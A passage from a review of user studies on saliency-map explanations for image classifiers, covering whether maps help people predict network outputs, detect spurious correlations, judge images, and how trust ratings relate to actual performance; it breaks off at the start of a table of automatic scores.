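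The study tested one network, two classes and one LRP rule. The researchers chose LRP over LIME because most people in their pilot studies preferred LRP's contours to LIME's patches, but the maps people prefer may not be the ones that help them most.

In another 2020 experiment, Shen and Huang showed people images that a network had mislabelled, gave them the correct label and asked them to pick the wrong label that the network had chosen. People who also saw saliency maps of those images guessed less accurately than people who did not. The task did not require people to apply what they had learned to a new image, so difficulty in doing that cannot be the only reason why people struggle to predict errors.

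### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested more methods and more kinds of image, and recruited lay users instead of people with a technical background. Their 1,150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers excluded people who failed a practice task with pictures of cats, a quiz on the instructions or a check that used a repeated image in the test.

Each of the three experiments used a different classification problem. In the first, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves that untrained people cannot classify, so participants had to work out which part of the leaf the network relied on. The third used two easily confused kinds of fox from ImageNet, and the aim was to understand why the network failed.

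The table gives the utility of five methods, where 1 means that the maps made no difference.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The sixth method, gradient times input, gave small gains at best.

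Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the biased network and the least useful for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the features the network uses. A snowy background is large, and Grad-CAM and occlusion mark it as a whole, whereas the plain gradient breaks it into scattered dots. The leaf network seemed to rely on the leaf's edge or veins, which are fine lines that the coarse methods blur. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the leaf results support it only weakly, because the five methods in the table differ by just 0.03 there.

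The maps made little difference to speed. In the husky experiment, participants took 169 seconds in total with Grad-CAM and 208 seconds with the plain gradient, but across all methods and experiments Colin and colleagues found no link between how long participants took and how useful the method was.

They also checked whether standard faithfulness scores could have predicted which maps would help. The most common one, Deletion, removes pixels in the order in which the map ranks them and records how quickly the class score falls. Deletion was a poor predictor of utility, and two other scores, including Insertion, which adds pixels instead of removing them, were no better. Six methods and three experiments give only 18 combinations to compare, and six of those come from the fox experiment, where no method helped. That is too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer cannot assume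 that people will learn more from a method because it has a better Deletion score.

Colin and colleagues argue that the maps failed for the foxes because a map shows where the important features are but not what they are. This is a particular problem if the maps highlight the same part, such as the head, on both kinds of fox. To test this explanation, they cut out the most highlighted patches for the two classes in each experiment and measured how similar the patches looked. The patches were generally more alike for the foxes than for the huskies and wolves or the leaves.

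Integrated Gradients is one exception to this pattern. Its maps helped with the leaves, even though its similarity score there was 0.411, slightly higher than any method's score on the foxes, including its own 0.388. Similar-looking patches may make a map harder to use, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

These experiments make it harder than the 2020 study did to give one answer for all saliency maps. Lay users learned a lot from the maps about a network that relied on the background, but nothing useful about one that confused two foxes.

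### Captions with a known answer

The researchers knew which cue the husky network used. The 2018 paper on TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class, had described a similar experiment in which participants were asked about the cue directly.

The developers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. For one network, the caption always named the object. For others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The developers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have been using the picture.

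Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at maps from one of two networks, one trained only with correct captions and the other only with random ones. They saw four photographs at a time with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For photographs of cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more.

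Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two methods never both conveyed the right answer.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did help people in the husky experiment, where they also had to notice that the network was using something other than the object. One likely reason is that those participants saw the network's labels, including the wrong ones, and could check their ideas against them. A wolf label on a photograph of a husky in snow is a strong hint even without a map. In the caption test, people saw only the maps and had to judge whether the colours on the letters outweighed those on the cab. Letters also have many sharp edges, which pixel-gradient maps tend to pick up. The caption test included neither Grad-CAM, the most useful method in the husky experiment, nor a group without maps.

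### Choosing the right map out of four

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, reversed the task by asking people to match maps to a class. They compared nine methods in three kinds of survey, each with around 20 to 25 responses from people who knew about AI but had never used explanation methods.

In the first survey, a VGG-16 network classified 20 kinds of animal with 96.6% accuracy. Participants saw a photograph and four maps, one for each of the network's four most likely classes, and tried to pick the map for the animal in the photograph. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing. A contrastive method that counts evidence for other classes as negative came second with 35.8%, ahead of the plain gradient with 31.7%. Integrated Gradients (22.2%) and FullGrad (23.7%), which combines gradients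 from many layers, did no better than guessing.

The result for Integrated Gradients fits the earlier finding that its maps keep the outline of the object and differ mainly in their plus and minus signs. Samuel and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM may have had an advantage because it marks large regions. Participants could also succeed by choosing whichever map covered the animal best, without understanding how the network works. They did better with the giant panda, gorilla and tiger than with the humpback whale, polar bear and rhinoceros.

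Participants in the other two surveys gave ratings from 1 to 5. In one, they judged whether the maps justified the network's wrong labels, and the averages for all nine methods fell between 3.11 and 3.38. In the other, they judged whether the maps of five photographs of the same bird species focused on the same parts. FullGrad scored highest with 4.51 and Grad-CAM lowest with 3.22, almost the opposite of their positions in the first survey.

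Samuel and colleagues count FullGrad among the best methods partly because of this consistency. But a method that marked the bird's head for every class would also look consistent, and nobody could use its maps to tell the classes apart. The matching task is better evidence of what people can learn from a map, even though its questions are about the animal, not the network's output.

### Classifying only the highlighted part

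Other researchers hide all but the most highlighted part of an image and ask people what the image shows. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. The network was ResNet-152, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Only 5% of each photograph remained visible. This part came from Grad-CAM, from XRAI, from the eye movements of an earlier group of 25 people, or from outlines those people drew around the area they found most relevant.

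Participants read a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw the visible part of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, 24 people often saw a photograph paired with a very different label. Someone who saw a dark square might not recognise it as an office monitor but could still rule out a desert. In the second experiment, another 24 people had to distinguish similar places, such as an office and a dining room. The table shows how often they were wrong.

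| Source of the visible part | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

XRAI worked better for single objects and Grad-CAM for indoor scenes. For landscapes, the two did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill with some of its surroundings and left out the more informative top. Indoors, XRAI tended to select shapes with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and dark screens, which could belong to either kind of room. Grad-CAM was more likely to show the dishes on a dining table.

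Speed followed the same pattern. For indoor scenes, people needed 1.29 seconds with XRAI and 0.98 seconds with Grad-CAM. When 32 of the participants later rated how well each visible part represented its label, they gave XRAI 8.6 out of 10 for objects and 4.5 for indoor scenes, and gave Grad-CAM 6.7 and 7.2. People's opinions of the maps agreed well with their performance on this task.

To test whether the visible parts were also enough for the network, Müller and colleagues gave it the same images and counted how often the correct class was among its five most likely ones. For objects, this happened in 50% of cases with XRAI and 30% with Grad-CAM, the same order as for people. The drawn outlines had the highest rate, 80%. For offices and dining rooms, the rate was zero whatever the source of the visible parts, although people had classified 94% of the Grad-CAM versions correctly.

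The percentages for people and the network are not directly comparable, because people had to accept or reject one label while the network chose among 365 and had not been trained on mostly black images. Even so, the network could not have recognised the rooms from the parts that let people recognise them easily. When the researchers revealed more of each indoor photograph, the network eventually did best with XRAI, the method people had found hardest.

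People in this task use their own knowledge of the world, so they recognise a dining room from its plates, whatever the network was responding to. As in comparisons with human outlines, an unfaithful map can outscore a faithful one. The task therefore measures how recognisable the highlighted content is, not whether people understand the network. Recognisability may still matter to someone who wants maps that people can read quickly.

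Müller and colleagues call their work basic research and say it cannot show whether maps are useful, since people would classify the whole photograph more easily than 5% of it.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) interpret a similar task more generously in *MorphoSHAP*. Their method applies SHAP to connected light or dark shapes instead of superpixels, and describes each shape by its size and a name such as "circle" or "elongated". In a study with 43 participants and 150 ImageNet photographs, people saw only the part of a photograph that a method had selected and guessed the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two methods that apply SHAP to other kinds of region. The paper calls this "forward simulation", a term for predicting a model's output, but participants guessed what the object was and did not predict the network's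 output.

When the same participants chose the explanation they found easiest to interpret, they picked MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM only 15.2%, even though they had guessed slightly more objects correctly with Grad-CAM. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median time, at 6.78 seconds per image, so people may have preferred it because it took less effort. These preferences would have been a poor guide to accuracy, unlike the ratings that Müller and colleagues collected.

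### Adding more information to the map

If saliency maps fall short because they show which parts of an image influence the network but not what it detects there, people should predict the network better when an explanation adds that information. Müller and colleagues agree that this is the problem, and suspect that maps are the wrong tool when the difficulty is working out what an image contains. Two studies have tested richer explanations, but neither is conclusive.

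A network can often classify a photograph from any one of several regions, as in the example of the dog with two ears, but a single map does not show that each region would be enough on its own. To study this, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small combinations that kept at least 90% of the network's original probability for the class. For 80% of ImageNet photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

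Their structured attention graph displays up to three such combinations. Below each one, it shows what is left after removing one patch, then another, with the network's probability at every step. A viewer can see, for instance, that the probability for "goldfinch" drops sharply without one patch and hardly changes without another.

The study compared these graphs with Grad-CAM and with I-GOS, a method that searches for an important region using Integrated Gradients. Sixty engineering students, divided into three groups, answered questions about ten photographs classified by a VGG network. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the students predicted which copy would get the higher probability for the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

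Students averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, when guessing would give 5. With the graphs, they were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whereas with either kind of map they were equally confident in both, like the people in the caption test. The graphs took longer to read.

This is a far larger gain than in any of the other prediction studies, but the questions suited the graphs. Students had to say what happens when parts of a photograph are covered, and the graph listed the network's probabilities for the same photograph with other parts covered. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Shitole and colleagues tested 40 more students to see how much this feature helped. Scores fell significantly without it, but stayed significantly above those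 for the two kinds of map. Scores also fell when students saw only the starting combinations, without the steps below them.

The steps with their probabilities therefore did help. They show how much the output changes when a feature disappears, which Alqaraawi and colleagues found missing from ordinary maps. The students needed to know how the regions work together. Their success does not support the idea that people need to know what the network detects in a patch as well as where the patch is, because the graphs do not show what it detects. The study did not test whether the students could apply what they learned to a new photograph.

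*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) maps named visual concepts, to show what the network responds to as well as where. A language model generates visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. ConEx then averages the network's internal activations for the segments that show the attribute and subtracts the average for other segments. The difference serves as the concept's signature in the network. The final map highlights places where the signature is present and LRP also assigns relevance to the class.

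Fifty-eight people took part in the study, which used a ResNet-50 network and five ImageNet classes. They saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, the last two being other methods that look for concepts. They could also recognise 70.5% of the ConEx concepts, 49.5% of the ACE concepts and 62.3% of the MCD concepts.

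These figures show that people can tell the concepts apart, which is necessary for the concepts to help them. But every method in the comparison used concepts, and nobody had to predict the network's output. The list of attributes also comes from a language model, so it contains things people have words for, while the network may be using a texture that has no name. To find out whether "yellow beak" helps people understand the network better than a coloured patch on the beak does, researchers would have to show one group the plain map and another the map with its concepts, then ask both to predict the network's labels for new photographs, as Colin and colleagues did with the foxes.

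## Whether maps help people find faults and judge images

A developer may use a saliency map to judge whether a network is fit for release, and a birdwatcher may use one to help name a bird. Müller's 2024 review covers such uses as well as predicting a network's output. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no map. A benefit appeared in 55.3% of these, no effect in 70.2% and a negative effect in 29.8%, with some studies reporting more than one type of result.

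The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can count several times. For example, a study would count as a benefit, a cost and no effect if maps improved people's predictions when the network was wrong, worsened them when it was right and left their speed unchanged. Of the 47 studies, 26 found a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 a cost, which makes 73 entries. A gain across a whole experiment also counts the same as a loss in one small part of it. The figures show that null results are common, but not how much maps help on average.

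Most of the 68 studies used lay users, and Müller kept studies even if their methods were weak.

Saliency maps performed worse than richer explanations, such as maps combined with example images, in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them. Müller cautions that researchers often design these studies to show off a new method.

### When the network is right and when it is wrong

The results make more sense when separated by task and by whether the network was right. In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the network was wrong. For example, in a 2021 experiment by Folke and colleagues, maps helped people predict the network's wrong labels but made them worse at predicting its correct labels for ordinary photographs. In image-focused tasks, according to Müller, maps helped only when the network was right. Müller finds this plausible because a map should expose the network's mistakes in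 AI-focused tasks and point to useful evidence in image-focused ones.

The evidence on image-focused tasks is thin. Müller cites five publications, but two of them, including Colin and colleagues' experiment with leaves, asked people to predict the network's label, and Müller's table lists both as AI-focused. Two more used maps to teach people categories, and the table lists no influence of the network's accuracy for either. That leaves one study, in which doctors diagnosed an eye disease.

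The whole pattern could also arise if maps simply make people rely less on their own view of an image, as the 2021 study of Bayesian Teaching suggested. If the network labels an octopus "eel", relying less on their own view helps people predict the label but makes them worse at naming the animal. If the network labels the octopus correctly, the effects reverse. People could therefore show this pattern without learning anything about when the network fails.

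Some of the results from image studies fit this account. Müller lists five publications in which maps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues that used handwritten digits, people shown maps agreed more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones.

### Knowing where to look

Müller's broader explanation is that saliency maps help when success depends on knowing where something is. If a network relies on snow, the map shows this by highlighting the snow. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, people can already see where the dog is, so a map adds little. A map also helps little in telling two similar foxes apart if the network uses the head of both, because it highlights the same place.

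Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players maps of the board positions that mattered to a chess program. Players chose better moves with one kind of map but worse moves with two others, because those highlighted either too few positions or too many.

The explanation is hard to test on past studies. Müller had to infer what each task demanded of people from its published description, and concedes that this invites errors. After a null result, it is easy to decide that location was not the real difficulty. Some results also fit the explanation poorly. In studies where people had to work out which features influence a network, maps sometimes helped, sometimes had no effect and sometimes did harm, although the task seems ideal for a saliency map. Better tests come from experiments in which the researchers planted a fault and knew where a map should reveal it.

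### Deciding whether a network is ready for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for customers.

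One network was sound, another had random weights in its last layer, and a third was trained on shuffled labels. In another condition, the sound network had to classify dog breeds that were missing from its training data. A fourth network was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees or a canyon for the beagle. The test photographs had the same backgrounds.

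Participants rejected the network with random weights, the one with shuffled labels and the one given unknown breeds, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong and rarely because of the maps.

The fault was harder to detect in the network that relied on backgrounds. Its labels were presumably mostly correct, since each background still matched the breed, so participants needed the maps to notice it. The table gives their average ratings.

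| Map | Sound network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound network when they saw plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty network slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. This may be because Integrated Gradients can keep the dog's outline in the map even when the network is using the background.

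For all three kinds of map, most participants said the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Some of them still recommended the network, and Adebayo and colleagues found that people rejected it less firmly than the others.

The study compared the maps only with one another, so we can't tell how participants would have rated the network from its labels alone. Müller nevertheless counts the study as evidence that maps help people find biases. The participants could also judge the labels for themselves because the images showed dogs. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might rely more on maps in a task they know nothing about.

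Some faults may not show up in maps. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after swapping 10% of the training labels. They compared its maps of the mislabelled photographs with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method, on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, so a developer looking for labelling errors would see almost the same map from either network.

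### Faults that nobody has warned about

A developer who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds knows what to look for in a map, but in practice nobody may have thought of the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much a warning helps. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some of them that the network might rely on irrelevant cues.

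Participants again rated a network that classified dog breeds. Some saw only its labels, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
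|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only labels recommended the faulty network at least as readily as the sound one. With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the faulty network was one point lower than with labels alone, a difference that was statistically significant only among people without a warning. The lower median was 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. Since the maps did have some effect, the word "ineffective" in the paper's title is accurate only if an effective explanation must lead people to reject the faulty network outright.

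Surprisingly, a warning did not help people using SmoothGrad. The researchers' measurements of the maps may explain why. They added a text tag to images and compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For dog photographs, SmoothGrad's similarity to the ideal was 0.76 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. A person who looked for the tag would have found it highlighted in both cases and could have wrongly judged the sound network to be faulty.

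Maps may therefore be more useful for spotting a possible fault than for ruling one out. Müller describes a similar result from a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues, in which maps helped people recognise that a network relied on an artefact but were less helpful for recognising that it did not. People in that study did better than chance with Grad-CAM but not with Integrated Gradients.

Other cues hardly appear in the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background instead of adding a tag, SmoothGrad's similarity to the ideal map fell to 0.30 for dogs and 0.20 for X-rays of hands. A tag is also easy to miss if the developer looks only at images without one. The researchers recommend choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class that the cue predicts, but this is possible only if the developer already suspects the cue.

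Professional developers have told interviewers that they find saliency maps useful. According to Müller, they use maps to form and test ideas about which features a network relies on and to notice when it attends to something unreasonable. But some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples, so they didn't establish whether it affected the whole dataset. Others found the work laborious or did not know what to change after finding a problem. Unlike participants who must rate a network from a few photographs, developers can combine maps with further tests, which may partly explain why the interviews and experiments differ.

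### Guessing a person's age

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess ages from photographs of faces, a task at which neither people nor the network was very accurate. The researchers chose equal numbers of photographs on which the network had been more accurate and less accurate than earlier human guesses, so participants had good reasons both to follow the network and to ignore it.

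Every participant who saw a prediction saw one from the same network, and only the maps differed. One group saw Integrated Gradients maps of that network, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. A second group saw maps from another network, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

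| Help | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the second network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a friendly robot | 8.0 |

The network's predictions helped participants, but the maps made no significant difference. Presenting the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, without any explanation of its predictions, worked as well as showing a real map. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year between two groups. It therefore rules out a large benefit with some confidence, but could have missed a benefit of a few months.

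Chu and colleagues also measured reliance by recording how far each guess was from the network's prediction. None of the maps changed this distance significantly, even when the prediction was poor. This counts against the idea that maps always make people give less weight to their own view. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that random maps moved guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the prediction.

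Many participants seemed willing to overlook a bad map. They rated how easy to understand and how reasonable the explanations were, giving the real maps an average of 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the highlighting missed the face but still accepted the network's predictions because the ages sounded mostly right. Another rejected predictions if the map did not mark an area that might matter, such as the neck or the skin under the eyes, but only a few participants described using the maps this way.

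Müller suggests that the participants already knew where to look and that their difficulty was turning wrinkles into a number. In one additional condition, however, Chu and colleagues showed people a set of example maps and told them that the most important areas were around the eyes and along any lines on the face. These people saw no predictions and no map of the face they were judging, but their error was about 1.2 years smaller than that of people with no help. Predictions alone reduced the error by about 1.8 years. Maps of individual faces without predictions had only small, non-significant effects. People could apparently use advice about where to look, but they got little of it from the maps of individual faces.

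### Accepting wrong predictions about birds

Participants in the age experiment could form their own opinion of a face, but most people cannot do this for a rare bird. *HIVE* tested explanations of bird species and of ImageNet objects with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of its four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce saliency maps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the image to examples from training.

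Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they chose the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures are for the explanations in general, but Müller's table gives the same conclusion for the saliency maps, which led people to believe predictions, including wrong ones, and did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

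HIVE compared participants' choices with random guessing, which Müller regards as a weak standard. It also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations. People may accept a computer's identification of an unfamiliar bird even without a map.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that people can differ greatly in how they use such scales. This makes the 60% figure less certain, but it matters less for the choice between four predictions, which has a correct answer.

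Participants preferred to have explanations even though these often failed to show them which prediction was right. They wanted a network to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give explanations up.

### Learning to recognise butterflies

Saliency maps have done better as teaching aids. In category learning, people practise telling similar things apart and get feedback after each attempt. Müller cites two studies in which this feedback included maps. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) taught people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) taught them to recognise birds. In both studies, people who practised with maps were more accurate in a later test.

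This result supports Müller's explanation well. A beginner may look at the whole butterfly when only one spot on the wing separates two species. The map highlights that spot, and the learner can see what it looks like. A face has no single spot that shows a person's age.

Teaching with maps also avoids some of the problems of using them to make decisions. Learners find out the correct answer during practice, so a map can't make a wrong label more persuasive. The lesson can also carry over to new images, much as people in Colin and colleagues' experiment learned what a network used to classify leaves.

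It is less clear how much the maps alone help. Both teaching systems also included a strategy for choosing which images to show, and Müller reports that in most comparisons, maps helped more within such larger systems than by themselves. A teacher using the method would probably need to choose good examples as well.

### Finding defects, mines and forbidden objects

If maps help when location matters, they should help people who search images for a small target, such as a factory inspector looking for a scratch or a security officer looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Psychologists studied this kind of help long before saliency maps became common, by having a technical system highlight suspicious areas. Müller reports that correct highlights consistently improved people's performance, while incorrect ones made them miss real targets or report targets that were not there.

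The 68 studies offer little direct evidence on whether saliency maps have the same benefit. Müller found target-detection experiments with saliency maps but excluded them because they did not separate the effect of the maps from that of the network's predictions. Müller therefore could not test the review's explanation on the task where it predicts the clearest gains.

Outside medicine, Richard and colleagues (2023) gave maps to experts who classify sonar images of underwater mines. The maps slowed the experts down and did not make them more accurate. Müller classifies the task as telling targets from similar-looking objects. Someone who can already see a suspicious shape on the seabed still has to decide whether it is a mine or a rock, and a highlight on the shape does not show which it is.

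In a 2024 experiment, Müller and two colleagues studied visual quality control, where inspectors look for faults in products. They designed the highlights themselves instead of computing them from a network, which let them control when the highlights were wrong. Misplaced highlights made people perform worse than those who had no explanations, and did more harm than any other error the simulated system made.

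In the age experiment, by contrast, random maps had no significant effect. This difference fits Müller's explanation. People guessing an age can ignore a blob on the wall behind the face, but inspectors who follow a misplaced highlight look at the wrong part of the product. If this explanation is right, inaccurate maps do the most harm in the same tasks where accurate maps could help most. Because the highlights were simulated, the inspection experiment cannot show how often maps from a real network would mislead an inspector.

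## Ratings of trust, satisfaction and confidence

People in the age-guessing experiment rated even random maps fairly favourably, so a map can get a good rating without containing any information about the network. Developers of saliency methods have nevertheless used such opinions since 2016, often to argue that their maps increase trust.

### Votes for new methods

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could identify the better of two networks from their saliency maps. On PASCAL VOC photographs, VGG-16 scored 79.09 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the older AlexNet scored 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that the predictions would not reveal which network was better. They showed 54 crowd workers a map from each network and asked which network was more reliable. Workers answered on a scale from −2 to 2,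 where positive numbers favoured VGG-16 and 1 meant "slightly more reliable". The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

Unlike most later trust tests, this test had a correct answer, and participants identified it. But it compared only two networks, which differ in design as well as accuracy. Any visible difference between their maps, such as crisper outlines, would have led people to the correct answer. Guided backpropagation can draw similar outlines for a network with random weights, so the crispness may have come from VGG-16's design and not from what it had learned. The maps were also not easy to read. In a separate task, Selvaraju and colleagues asked workers which of two objects a Guided Grad-CAM map showed. The workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

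Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a weaker test of Grad-CAM++. They showed 13 people with no knowledge of the field 250 ImageNet photographs, each with a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map. The participants knew the class of each photograph but not which method had produced which map. They picked the map that best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, which the researchers split among the three options in proportion to the participants' answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

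Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the network. But participants had chosen the map that best described the object, and a map covering a whole snake would describe the snake better regardless of which parts of the image the network used. The photographs also came from five classes that the researchers selected because VGG-16 recognised them especially well.

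Both maps in every pair explained the same network and the same label, so the network was equally reliable whichever map a person preferred. If one map led to more trust than the other, at most one of those levels of trust could have been correct, and there was no way to tell which from the vote.

Trust is warranted if people trust the network more when it is right than when it is wrong, so a test of warranted trust must include both right and wrong labels. Suppose people who see map A accept 90% of labels, whether right or wrong, while people who see map B accept 80% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones. Map A would score higher on a test with only right labels. But if 80 of 100 labels were right, people would judge 74 correctly with map A and 80 with map B.

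Papers on later methods used the same kind of vote. *SS-CAM* (2020) introduced a method from the same family as Grad-CAM and had 10 people with no knowledge of deep learning choose among six maps of each image, two of them from versions of the new method, or answer "not sure". The paper took the votes as evidence of "higher human interpretability and trust", although the participants had again chosen the map that best explained the object in the picture.

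### Different performance, similar trust

In 2025, Kares and colleagues compared ratings, performance and automatic scores in one experiment. They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw explanations from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). The experiment used ResNet-50 and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

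For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs of the class the network would get right. After all 12 classes, they filled in the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues and answered three questions about trust in the maps and three about trust in the network. They also rated how trustworthy the network was, for example whether its decisions seemed transparent.

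The table shows the average for each group. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trustworthiness of the network | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
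| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups. For trust in the maps, the study rules out a difference of more than about 0.4 points in either direction between Grad-CAM and the other two methods, but not a smaller one. The researchers expected human vision to favour edges over surfaces, so before collecting the data they predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it, but neither prediction came true.

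Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions for single photographs than LIME users. They also made fewer than guided backpropagation users, but that difference was not significant. Satisfaction and trust ratings would have given no reason to choose Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most.

Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may partly reflect how the maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues followed common practice and laid the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none. All groups could see the original photograph directly above the map, but only Grad-CAM users could see at once which part of the object the colours covered. The researchers acknowledge that this may have helped Grad-CAM users.

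Participants also seem to have overestimated what they had learned. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a network. Participants then got 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

No group worked without maps, so the experiment shows only that Grad-CAM did better than the other two. All three kinds of map may have helped, or none, or LIME may have made people's estimates worse. A person who saw only the three photographs, or who gave the same sensible estimate for every class, might have come just as close to the true accuracy. The ratings also lack a comparison group, so a trust score of 3.2 could be higher or lower than the score people would have given the network without any explanation. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues,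 in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations or random ones found that explanations increased trust.

The participants had technical degrees, but about 52% had never used a saliency map and only six reported a lot of experience with them. The results therefore describe educated newcomers who had read a short introduction. Kares and colleagues expect laypeople to do worse but did not test any.

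An earlier comparison by Khadivpour and colleagues found that people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME and considered it easier to understand. Those participants ranked the methods, whereas each participant in the study by Kares and colleagues rated only one. Small differences are easier to notice side by side, so both results could be correct.

### Automatic scores for the same maps

Kares and colleagues also computed seven automatic scores for the maps their participants had seen.

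| Score | What counts as good | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
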